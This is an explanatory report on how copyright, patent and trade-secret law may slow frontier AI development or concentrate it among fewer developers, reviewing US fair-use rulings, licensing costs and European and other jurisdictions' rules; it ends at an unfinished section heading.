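# Does intellectual property law slow frontier AI or concentrate it in fewer hands?

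## How could intellectual property law slow AI development or concentrate it?

Intellectual property law, mainly copyright, patents and trade secrecy, lets people and companies control how others use what they have written, invented or kept confidential. Owners can permit a use by granting a licence, usually with conditions and often for a price. Legislators wrote these rules for books, machines and business know-how, long before anyone trained an AI model on much of the public internet.

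Companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, now face all of these rules at once. Authors, newsrooms, record labels and film studios accuse them of copying works without permission. The data-visualisation site Information is Beautiful counted over 100 lawsuits against AI companies by June 2026, most of them about copyright (*Who's Suing Whom in AI?*, 2026). The parties mostly argue over who should pay whom, but the outcome could also change AI development itself. The law could delay frontier progress. It could also concentrate development, by leaving fewer independent developers at or near the frontier or by raising the share that the largest ones hold.

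### How developers make a frontier model, and which rights attach

Developers first collect text, images, audio and code, much of it from the web, then clean it and remove duplicates. In pretraining, they feed this data in batches through a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and software repeatedly changes the weights to improve the network's predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In post-training, people write or rate sample answers and the developer rewards the model for good ones. Some developers also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Finally, the developer either releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, or keeps the weights on its own machines and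 sells access.

Copyright matters most at the first of these stages. It is the exclusive right to copy, adapt, distribute, perform or display an original work, and an author gets it automatically, without registering. It covers the way an author expresses something and leaves facts and ideas free for everyone. Carrier and Slater (2025) explain the economic reason for copyright in *Worried About AI Monopoly?*. If anyone could copy a book, its price would fall to the cost of one more copy, which is close to zero for a digital file, and fewer people could afford to write books.

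Training involves a great deal of copying. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), developers download works, convert them to other formats, load them onto fast storage and reproduce them briefly in each training batch. Some chatbots also fetch and copy articles when a user asks a question, and some outputs closely resemble protected works. The Office adds that if a model has memorised substantial passages, its weights may count as a copy, so a person who downloads and copies the weights may also infringe. This matters particularly for open-weight models. The Office's analysis does not bind courts. It was issued in May 2025 as a pre-publication version, and a year later the law firm Lowenstein Sandler was still discussing what a final version might add, in *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report*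 (2026).

A patent is a government grant that lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for twenty years from the application, in exchange for publishing how it works. Patents in AI can cover chip designs, network architectures and techniques for faster training. Inventing the same thing independently is not a defense, so a developer can infringe a patent it has never heard of.

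Trade secrecy protects information that has commercial value because others do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The weights of a closed model qualify, and so does the recipe, meaning the data mix, filtering rules and training settings. Theft and breach of confidence are illegal, but a rival may legally work out the same recipe independently. A company that publishes its weights gives up secrecy over them but can still keep the recipe secret.

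When a developer releases a model, it can prohibit distillation through a contract that bars customers from using the model's outputs to train a competing one. The contract binds only the people who agreed to it, though, whereas copyrights and patents apply to everyone.

### The fair use defence

In the United States, a developer that has copied works without a licence relies mainly on fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Congress wrote it into the copyright statute in 1976, with four factors for judges to weigh, in the section of the U.S. Code headed *Limitations on exclusive rights* (2008 edition):

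- Judges look at the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or serves nonprofit education.
- They consider the nature of the copied work, where a novel usually gets more protection than a table of facts.
- They ask how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was to the whole.
- They ask what the use does to the market for the work, or to its value.

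US courts weigh the four fair use factors without a fixed formula. The Copyright Office expects the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the work to carry the most weight in AI cases, and it expects only some training to qualify as fair use. It considers noncommercial research likely to be fair if the outputs contain no portions of the works, and copying from pirate sites to produce competing content unlikely to be fair when licences are reasonably available. The first US rulings on training differ on the use of pirated books. Several other jurisdictions, including the EU, Japan and Singapore, instead have statutory exceptions for text and data mining, which permit copying works for computational analysis under conditions that vary by jurisdiction.

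### A test for each effect

An intellectual property right acts as a brake on AI only if the frontier advances later than it would have without that right, or with a weaker version of it. Carrier and Slater cite the $1.5 billion that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay to settle a suit by authors. That payment is a brake only if it delayed a model or made one worse than it would have been, and showing this would take evidence of that effect, not just of the payment. The test must also count the progress that a right encourages. A patent may hold up the people who must license an invention, but if the inventor would not have bothered without the prospect of a patent, the frontier is further along because of it.

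Intellectual property law concentrates AI development if fewer independent developers stay near the frontier than would have without it, or if the leaders end up with a larger share. The answer can depend on the threshold for "near," such as a set number of months behind the best model. A company that only adapts a model someone else trained should not count as independent, since it depends on that developer for every new generation.

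AI development would be concentrated even without intellectual property law because of the cost of chips and salaries, so a count of frontier developers cannot by itself show how much the law adds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copyhype, a copyright blog that defends licensing, argues that collecting, cleaning and processing data at the scale AI companies want would be expensive even without copyright.

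### Four forms that a right can take

The same intellectual property right can take quite different forms for a developer, and who it hurts depends more on the form than on the branch of law.

**A ban** occurs when the owner refuses permission or a court orders the developer to stop. If the input is essential, everyone slows down, and this is the clearest case of intellectual property law slowing AI development. But inputs are usually easier for some developers to get than for others. Google and Meta can train on what users post to their services under their standard terms, as Carrier and Slater point out, and Google has already scanned 40 million books. A ban on unlicensed copying therefore leaves some established firms with a large private stock of material, while new entrants start with none.

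The effect of a price per use depends almost entirely on what counts as a use. If the owner takes a percentage of the developer's revenue, the charge grows with the firm and is roughly neutral between large and small developers. Ed Newton-Rex, a commenter in the Copyright Office's inquiry, reported that small companies were already making revenue-share deals with no payment up front, and the Office thought such terms might suit small developers. A charge on revenue would still make every model a little less profitable to build, so it could slow development slightly.

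A price per work copied is in effect a fixed cost, because a model needs about the same amount of text whether a thousand people use it or a billion. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) reports that HarperCollins licensed books for AI training at $5,000 a title. At that rate, licensing all of Books3, a dataset of about 170,000 pirated books, would cost $850 million, which is more than many estimates of the rest of the cost of training a model. A bulk buyer would surely negotiate a lower price, but a small developer that wanted the same books would face the same starting price as a large one.

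Some costs of intellectual property law are fixed, meaning they do not vary with the size of the business. Large content deals often work this way. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's list of deals, and News Corp's agreement with OpenAI is worth more than $250 million over five years. Legal advice is also a fixed cost, as is the labour of finding copyright owners, which is needed because no complete register of copyright works exists. Carrier and Slater note that people own the rights to the comments they write on websites, that most books still in copyright are out of print, and that old publishing contracts often leave it unclear whether the author or publisher controls training rights.

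This example compares how much of a year's revenue each kind of charge would take from two hypothetical developers, one with annual revenue of $10 billion and the other with $100 million.

| Charge | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of revenue | 5% | 5% |
| Flat fee of $60 million | 0.6% | 60% |
| 170,000 books at $5,000 each | 8.5% | 850% |

A large firm can pay a flat fee for data without changing its plans, so the fee does little to delay the frontier. A small firm has to raise the money, do without the data or leave the market. The fee therefore concentrates AI development while barely slowing it. The Copyright Office agrees that licensing is always easier for those with more money, and more so as the number of works grows, but notes that computing power may well cost small firms more than licences do.

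Sometimes it is uncertain whether a developer needs permission at all. In November 2026, Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan was considering whether training is fair use, in a group of cases that authors and news publishers had brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Albanese, 2026) counts 26 of the first 52 for the plaintiffs, 18 for the defendants and eight neutral. The Justice Department had separately urged the judge to find training fair. Plaintiffs filed eight more AI copyright suits that month, according to *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026). Buying data does not remove the doubt either. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that a buyer cannot tell by inspecting a dataset whether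 the seller had the right to sell it.

It is harder to say which companies legal uncertainty hurts most. A company with large profits from other products can settle a bad case and carry on, while a start-up with a single model may lose its investors at the first serious claim, which suggests that uncertainty concentrates AI development. But Shishene Jing, in ProMarket's *Anticompetitive Acquiescence* debate, argues that content owners have little incentive to sue small, cash-poor start-ups, so a rule requiring licences may hardly affect them in practice. If Jing is right, the leading companies bear most of the legal risk. A start-up would presumably lose this protection as it grew, though, and would no longer be small or poor by the time it reached the frontier.

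### When many people own the pieces

One copyright rarely gives its owner much power, since a developer can usually drop a single book from its training data. *Antitrust Regulation of Copyright Markets* (2024) argues that the danger comes from mass aggregation, because a company that holds a very large catalogue can charge high prices or keep newcomers out. Scattered ownership causes different problems. An anticommons is a resource that goes underused because too many owners can each block its use. A patent thicket is a set of overlapping patents, held by many owners, all of which a product maker must clear. Royalty stacking occurs when separate owners each charge for the same product and the total exceeds what one owner would ask. Hold-up occurs when an owner waits until someone has invested and cannot easily change course, and then demands a high price.

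The hold-up problem applies fairly well to AI training. A developer can leave a work out before pretraining at almost no cost, but removing it afterwards may require retraining the model. A copyright owner who comes forward late can therefore ask for a payment closer to the cost of a new training run than to the value of one book.

### Why the effects can coincide or cancel

An intellectual property right can both slow AI development and concentrate it. If a court bans unlicensed copying of books, for example, every developer loses some useful text, which may delay the next model. Developers without a private stock of text lose the most, which leaves fewer competitors. A fixed cost can also have both effects, though less directly, if the firms it drives out would have contributed new methods or pushed the leaders to move faster.

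These effects can also offset each other. If lawsuits and damages fall mainly on the richest companies, the leaders slow down and the followers catch up, so development becomes both slower and less concentrated. Concentration might speed up frontier development if the surviving firms gather the chips, staff and profits that rivals would otherwise have shared, and that gain could offset a delay caused by licensing. Different rights may also have opposing effects on the same company. Copyright fees might burden a small developer, for example, while weak enforcement of terms restricting the use of model outputs lets it catch up cheaply by distillation. Theory alone therefore does not determine the direction of the total effect, and a finding of no net change might conceal two large effects.

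Lawmakers wrote copyright and patent law to reward authors and inventors, so any change in the pace or structure of AI development is a by-product. Companies, however, may use the law deliberately to hold back rivals. Lemley and Noti-Victor suspect large AI firms of anticompetitive acquiescence, which means accepting a cost they could have fought because it hurts their rivals more. On this account, OpenAI and Amazon buy licences that fair use might have spared them, partly so that start-ups will have to buy licences too. Jing rejects the conclusion but, in ProMarket's *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism* (2026), concedes that the licensing is puzzling, since some of these companies pay content owners who have not sued. The Copyright Office mentions two more innocent motives, avoiding legal uncertainty and obtaining high-quality material that is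 not otherwise available. A firm could have all of these motives at once.

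## What have US courts decided about training on copyrighted works?

US courts have not settled whether a developer needs permission to train an AI model on copyrighted works. In June 2025, two federal trial judges in San Francisco ruled for the developers of chatbot models, but their reasoning conflicted. In September 2026, the first appeals court to reach the question ruled against a start-up that had trained a legal search engine on a competitor's material. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, and an appeals court's ruling binds only the federal courts in its region, so for now the answer depends partly on where the copyright owner sues.

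### A start-up that trained on its rival's headnotes

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database that lawyers pay to search. Its editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion, and link each one to the passage it summarises. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would take a legal question in ordinary English and return relevant passages from judicial opinions. To train it, Ross needed many questions paired with good and bad answers. It asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor (Bibas, 2025, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*).

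Ross then paid LegalEase Solutions for roughly 25,000 training memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, which the memo writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. According to the later appeal opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The memos therefore reproduced some of the Westlaw editors' wording and their judgement about which passage answers which question. Ross converted the memos into numerical data for training. Its users saw only passages from judicial opinions, which are not copyrighted, and never headnotes.

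Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge in Delaware, decided in 2023 that a jury should hear most of the case. In February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters on the main issues. The company had accused Ross of copying 21,787 headnotes. Bibas reviewed one by one the 2,830 for which Ross's own expert had found that the memo questions resembled the headnotes and differed from the opinions. For 2,243 of them, he found the copying too obvious for a reasonable jury to doubt.

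Bibas then held that Ross's copying was not fair use. Two of the four factors favored Ross, because headnotes are not very creative and Ross never showed them to the public. But the two that matter most, the purpose of the use and its effect on the market, favored Thomson Reuters. Bibas found that Ross had used the headnotes to build a product that did the same job as Westlaw. Ross cited earlier cases that allowed companies to copy software as an intermediate step, but Bibas answered that those companies had to copy code to reach the unprotected ideas inside it, while Ross could have written its own questions. On market effect, he counted harm to Westlaw and to a "potential market for AI training data", whether or not Thomson Reuters had ever sold such data. Ross had not met its burden of showing that no such market existed.

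Bibas considered both issues hard enough to let the appeals court review them before trial, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal* (2026). The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld his decision on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the three judges, called the dispute "an ordinary copyright case". Courts are much more willing to excuse a use that is transformative, meaning that it has a new purpose or character. The court accepted that training was an intermediate step that might make Ross's use slightly different from Westlaw's, but found the use "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

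Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, goes through the appeal opinion factor by factor. The judges noted that Ross could have written its questions from about ten million free judicial opinions, but used the headnotes because that was easier. They also found that the third factor, the amount copied, no longer favored Ross. Ross argued that it had taken only 0.08 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court replied that each headnote is a complete work. In a footnote, the judges said that Ross's attempt to get into Westlaw with a law-firm investor's login counted against its good faith, to the extent that good faith still matters.

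*US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reports that the judges at the June hearing spent much of their time on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative. Lost licence fees also came up. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Thomson Reuters offered Ross's own payment to a third party as evidence that a market for training data existed. Ross replied that there was no such market, since nobody else had used headnotes for AI. But according to Brinsa, the appeals court decided the fourth factor for Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. That is a more conventional ground than the one Bibas added, and if it was sufficient, the court did not need to decide whether lost training fees count.

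### How far the Ross ruling reaches

Ross's system did not write anything, as both Bibas and Montgomery-Reeves pointed out. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers nonetheless expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues for a broad reading in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance objects to the ruling even as applied to Ross, arguing in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways.

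The part most likely to carry over is how the court identified the purpose, which was to ask what the finished product was for rather than treat training as a purpose in itself. This gives no single answer for a chatbot, because people use one chatbot for thousands of things. A chatbot that summarises the news for someone who would otherwise have read a newspaper looks quite like Ross, but the same model writing code does not look like a substitute for a newspaper. The point about necessity may help generative developers, since nobody has ten million free documents that would replace most of the web, although a court would want evidence that the copyrighted part is needed.

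Ross is also a clear case of an owner using copyright to refuse a new competitor. Bibas rejected Ross's defence that Thomson Reuters was misusing its copyrights to stifle competition, and he had already ruled against Ross's antitrust claims. Ross had closed in 2021, citing the cost of the suit. The case is decent evidence that copyright can protect an established firm in legal search, but much weaker evidence about frontier AI, because Ross never tried to build a general-purpose model, and a frontier developer that one publisher turns down can usually train on something else.

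### Two rulings on chatbots in one week

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic over the books it had used for its Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies from sites such as Library Genesis. Later it bought millions of print books, many of them second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the files in a central library, which it meant to hold permanently, and chose sets of books from it for training.

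Judge William Alsup ruled on each kind of copying separately on 23 June 2025. He held that training was fair use and highly transformative, since the models used the books to learn to produce something different. The authors did not allege that Claude had given its users copies of their work, and he said such a claim would make a different case. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic had paid for each copy and was only replacing paper with a file. Keeping the pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic had kept some even after deciding not to train on them, and Alsup doubted that any later use could justify taking books from a pirate site when they were for sale. The $1.5 billion settlement ended the case before trial, so no appeals court reviewed his ruling on training.

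Judge Vince Chhabria, in the same courthouse, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* on 25 June. Thirteen authors had sued over Meta's Llama models. Meta had considered paying for books but found that publishers often did not hold the rights it wanted, then downloaded books from pirate libraries. The authors argued that Llama could reproduce parts of their books, but the evidence showed that it would not produce more than about 50 words from any of them, even when testers tried to make it. They also argued that they had lost licence fees, but Chhabria held that those fees do not count as harm.

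Meta's win was narrow, though. Chhabria wrote that the authors "made the wrong arguments and failed to develop a record" for the right one. He thought the right argument was probably market dilution, the theory that a model harms authors by flooding the market with competing works that do not copy theirs. The authors had barely mentioned it and offered no evidence for it, while Meta had an expert's analysis that found no effect on their sales. Chhabria said that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. His decision also bound only the thirteen authors, because the case was not a class action.

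The two judges also disagree about piracy. Alsup treated the download as a separate act that needed its own justification. Chhabria considered it together with the training it served, so he did not find it decisive. A developer that downloads a pirated book, trains on it once and deletes it might therefore win before Chhabria and lose before Alsup. Chhabria did leave open a separate claim that Meta had distributed books to others while downloading them through a file-sharing network.

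### Three ways to count market harm

Most of the disagreement concerns the fourth fair use factor, the effect of the use on the market for the work. In a brief against Ross, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity and the Writers Guild of America West listed three harms: direct substitution, lost licensing and market dilution. The harms a court accepts matter a good deal to the structure of AI development, because each would put the cost on different companies.

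Everyone accepts that lost sales count against fair use when the new product replaces the old one. That was the main problem for Ross, which compared itself with Westlaw in its advertisements and had customers that included law firms that had switched from Westlaw. Substitution is harder to show for a general chatbot unless its outputs contain the work or something close to it. If courts count only this kind of harm, frontier developers can mostly protect themselves by filtering what their models produce, and the companies at risk are those building a rival to the source they trained on.

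Lost licence fees are more contentious because counting them as harm is circular. An author who claims a lost fee assumes that the developer needed a licence. The developer needed one only if training was not fair use, which is the question the loss is supposed to help the court answer. Every fair use involves a fee that somebody did not pay, so if all such fees counted, the fourth factor would always favour the owner.

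The usual reply is that courts can count some fees without counting all of them. The Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, did this in a 1994 case about Texaco scientists who had photocopied journal articles. It counted only fees from markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop, and publishers were already selling photocopying licences through a clearing house. Supporters of copyright owners say AI training now has the same kind of market, and deals like the one between News Corp and OpenAI show that developers will pay.

 

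That reply is good but incomplete. A developer may pay because it fears a lawsuit, in which case the market exists only because the law is unclear, and the argument is circular again. Many deals also cover more than training, such as the right to show articles to users. Courts have often refused to count lost licensing fees as market harm when the use is transformative. The Second Circuit refused in 2006, when a publisher reproduced Grateful Dead concert posters in a history of the band, but in 2018 it counted the fees that Fox News lost to a service that let clients search and watch television clips. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count training fees after finding training highly transformative. Bibas counted them after finding that Ross's use was not transformative, so the three rulings conflict less than they seem to.

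The Copyright Office takes a middle position in its 2025 report. It thinks unlicensed training should weigh against fair use where developers can obtain licences, but that there is no market to harm where licensing is impractical. This is a sensible reading of the case law, but it can hurt competition. Each licence a rich developer buys is evidence that a market exists, which makes the fair use defence harder for the next developer, who may not be able to afford a licence.

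Dilution is the newest theory and the least tested. Chhabria argued from the statute, under which courts consider the effect of the use on the market for the work, and which does not require the competing product to resemble it. Courts rarely had to consider dilution before, because a single parody or quotation cannot flood a market, whereas a language model can help one person produce many books quickly. Chhabria expected typical romance or spy novels to be vulnerable, and books by well-known authors much less so, because their readers want that author in particular. The Copyright Office also endorsed the theory, while admitting that it was uncharted territory.

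Alsup rejected the market dilution theory two days before Chhabria adopted it. He compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works, and he thought copyright law does not protect authors from that sort of competition. Chhabria replied that teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. The scale is certainly different, but that doesn't answer the objection that copyright protects an author's expression and not her share of the market. Authors would also have to show that the competing works result from copying their books, and a model trained only on licensed and public-domain text might produce about as many.

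If courts do accept the dilution argument, it would probably burden the largest developers most, because their models produce the most text. A duty to buy licences, by contrast, is hardest on small developers.

### The OpenAI cases and other suits

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and its case is now one of a group before Judge Stein in Manhattan. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Both sides have now argued about summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the facts are not in real dispute. Microsoft asked for a finding that training on books and news is fair use (Law360, *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*). In October the news organisations asked Stein to reject that finding, arguing that the technology companies want to be free to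 copy entire articles (Law360, *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*). Stein had not ruled by 2 November 2026, when Rijo's article appeared, although earlier orders had narrowed some of the claims.

Stein is bound by the Second Circuit, whose decisions on licence fees support both sides, but not by the Third Circuit or the San Francisco judges. Several outside briefs attack the dilution theory, so he may be the next judge to address it. This time the plaintiffs had a year's notice of what Chhabria wanted to see.

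The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, filed a brief supporting neither side. Rijo reports its view that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers probably was not. A ruling along those lines would not affect the models, but it would impose costs on products that answer questions from current web pages.

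Other large suits concern different kinds of work, and some depend more on what a model produces than on how the developer trained it.

| Suit | Filed | Works | Main issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getty Images v. Stability AI | 2023, refiled in 2025 | Photographs | Copying an image library to train an image generator that competes with it |
| Concord and other music publishers v. Anthropic | 2023 | Song lyrics | Training on lyrics, and answers that repeat them |
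| Major record labels v. Suno and Udio | 2024 | Sound recordings | Generated songs that compete with recordings; Universal and Warner settled with Udio in 2025, and Warner with Suno |
| Advance Local and other publishers v. Cohere | 2025 | News articles | Training, and answers that reproduce or summarise articles |
| Disney and Universal v. Midjourney | 2025 | Film and television characters | Generated images of recognisable characters |

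### What a developer can rely on today

A developer that wants legal certainty can use text that is out of copyright, material it created itself, and works licensed from the rights holder. For other works, its legal position depends on how it got the data and what the finished product does.

| Practice | Position in late 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training on public-domain or properly licensed works | Safe | No infringement to excuse |
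| Buying print books, scanning them and training a generative model | Fairly safe, not settled | Alsup found both steps fair; a dilution claim with good evidence could change the result |
| Training on articles and other text copied from the open web | Undecided | Pending before Stein |
| Downloading pirated books only to train on them | Unsafe | Alsup doubted that this could be fair; Chhabria excused it on a thin record |
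| Keeping a library of pirated books | Unsafe | Alsup's ruling and the settlement that followed |
| Training on a competitor's content to replace its product | Unsafe | The Third Circuit's ruling in Ross |
| Letting a model output long passages of protected works | Unsafe | Alsup and Chhabria both relied on the absence of such outputs |
| Fetching articles and reproducing them in answers | Undecided, with more risk than training | Even some supporters of fair use for training oppose it |

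Licensing the 170,000 titles in Books3 at the HarperCollins rate would cost $850 million. If Alsup is right that one lawful copy is enough, a developer could instead buy them for $3.4 million at, say, $20 each, plus the cost of scanning. A small developer could plausibly raise that. Buying copies works mainly for print books, because e-books and news sites usually come with contract terms that restrict copying, and Alsup did not have to decide what happens when a developer breaks them.

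## Do stricter rules in one country move AI development to another?

Copyright law can change where a developer trains a model, but there is little evidence that it has changed where AI companies set up. Each country's copyright law generally covers only copying that happens there, so a developer facing a strict rule can rent chips in another country and train there. Europe is trying to close that gap. Its courts are deciding whether a model itself contains copies of its training data, and the EU's AI Act extends copyright duties to models trained abroad.

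### What the main jurisdictions allow

A 2019 EU directive contains two copyright exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural institutions such as libraries, and owners cannot opt out of it. Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies, if they have lawful access to the works and the owner has not reserved the right to mine them. Online, owners normally reserve that right in a form that software can read. According to *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (Kochetkov, 2025), there was still no agreed format in December 2025, when the European Commission opened a consultation on one.

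The UK government wanted a similar opt-out system and held a public consultation on it. Kochetkov reports more than 11,500 responses, of which 88% favoured requiring licences in all cases and 3% favoured the government's plan. He reads this as a public mandate, but respondents chose to take part, and writers and musicians had more reason than most to do so.

| Jurisdiction | Rule for commercial training | Can owners refuse? | Status |
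|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Article 4 permits mining of lawfully accessible works | Yes, by reserving their rights | In force, but the EU's top court has not yet ruled on generative AI |
| Japan | Article 30-4 permits data analysis and other uses that do not aim at enjoying the work | No, but the exception excludes uses that unreasonably harm the owner, such as copying a database sold for analysis | In force since 2019 |
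| Singapore | The Copyright Act permits computational analysis of works the user can lawfully access | No, and a contract cannot remove the permission | In force since 2021 |
| UK | The mining exception covers only noncommercial research | Yes, since commercial miners need a licence | The government's March 2026 report dropped its preference for an opt-out system without choosing a replacement |
| India | Developers could train on any lawfully accessed work and would pay a royalty | No | A government committee proposed this compulsory licence in December 2025 |
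| China | No specific exception; 2023 rules require AI services to respect intellectual property when training | Unclear | Courts in Guangzhou and Hangzhou found AI services liable in 2024 over images of the character Ultraman, which concerned outputs more than training |

China's written rules are stricter than Japan's or Singapore's, but its courts and regulators may be lenient in practice. The Hangzhou court indicated that it would judge training more leniently than outputs. So it is hard to say how much freer a Chinese developer is than an American one, whose position under fair use is also unsettled.

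### Training somewhere else

Poesen (2025), in *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI*, applies the EU's Rome II Regulation, which determines which country's law governs a cross-border dispute. For training, that is the law of the country where the training took place. If a company in Paris trains on chips in Texas, US law therefore governs that copying. Its engineers can stay in Paris, but the company would also have to download and store the data in Texas for US law to govern those steps, because they are copying too.

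The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Stability is a British company, but Getty had no evidence that the model was trained in the UK, so it dropped its claim about training during the trial and has pursued that claim in the United States instead. The location of the chips decided which court could hear the main complaint. This doesn't mean Stability chose the location to avoid British courts, since the computing it rented was abroad anyway.

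### Whether a model contains copies

A developer that trains a model abroad usually still wants to sell it at home. If the weights contain copies of protected works, storing or distributing the model in Germany is copying in Germany, so training it in Texas does little to avoid German copyright law. It is hard to decide whether weights contain copies because a model does not store text as a hard drive does, yet it can reproduce exact passages from its training data, as the legal site Verfassungsblog (2025) explained.

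Getty's remaining copyright claim raised this question. UK law prohibits businesses from knowingly importing an "infringing copy", and Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was one because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. On 4 November 2025, Judge Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as software, could be an infringing copy, but she rejected the claim because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. The following month, she gave Getty permission to appeal that decision.

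A week after that ruling, the Munich Regional Court decided a case that GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, brought against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Because ChatGPT produced the lyrics in response to simple prompts, the court inferred that the model had memorised them. It held that lyrics stored in a model's weights are copies, even though they exist there only as numbers. The text-and-data-mining exception did not cover these copies, the court held, because keeping a whole lyric goes beyond analysing it. It also held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers.

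The law firm Hannes Snellman, which expected OpenAI to appeal the Munich ruling, described the British court's conclusion as completely different. But the evidence also differed. Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs, while GEMA could show that OpenAI's model output the lyrics. A British judge might well agree with the Munich court if a model reproduced the lyrics of whole songs.

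Hannes Snellman also takes the Munich ruling to mean that developers in Germany would need licences to train on copyrighted material. That seems too broad. The court accepted that the exception can cover the copies a developer makes while assembling a dataset, and objected to what the model retained. A developer that prevents memorisation, for example by removing duplicate texts before training, would have a much better defence, though it would be hard to prove that a model has memorised none of millions of works.

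Bonadio (2026), in the Google-funded study *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argues that training encodes statistical patterns and so is not reproduction. He acknowledges that more evidence on the technical steps would be valuable. The GEMA lyrics are a difficult case for this view, because a detailed enough pattern of one song is hard to distinguish from a copy of it.

### Like Company v. Google

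The EU's Court of Justice can settle some of this for all member states. In its first generative AI case, Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, accuses Google of using its articles to train Gemini and of reproducing them in the chatbot's answers. The court heard the case in March 2026, and Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges in a non-binding opinion on 3 November. They are still deliberating, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

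Advocate General Szpunar recommended that the court decline to answer the questions about training. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and the publisher was relying on press publishers' special right over online uses, which in his view do not include training. He gave his opinion on training anyway. He thinks training involves copying protected works, contrary to Bonadio, but that the text-and-data-mining exception generally permits it (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He warned that his views on hypothetical matters were sometimes only provisional (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

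He was less favourable to chatbots that fetch articles to answer a question. In his view, Google may infringe if Gemini gets around a paywall or another effective block, or if an answer reuses an article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, Like Company's own example does not seem to meet the test. Gemini had summarised an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and had invented a pool, its measurements and the public's reaction.

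If the judges follow Szpunar, European law will be fairly permissive about training and stricter about answers. Moving its chips abroad would not help a developer avoid the rules on answers, because users would still read them in Europe. *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement*, a post on the IPKat blog, reported that in another case a different Advocate General seemed to think copyright could be enforced in a country if people there can reach the material online, even if the publisher is not aiming at them. The blog thought this might help copyright owners act against models trained outside the EU.

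The opt-out on which Szpunar's view of training relies may also be weaker than it looks. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, notes that Szpunar acknowledges Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot. A publisher that blocks them may disappear from search results, and search brings in most of its readers. Schrepel concludes that publishers have much less bargaining power than Szpunar assumes. Publishers can block the crawler of a start-up that has no search engine without losing search traffic, so an opt-out rule could leave Google with more material than its smaller rivals.

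### Recital 106

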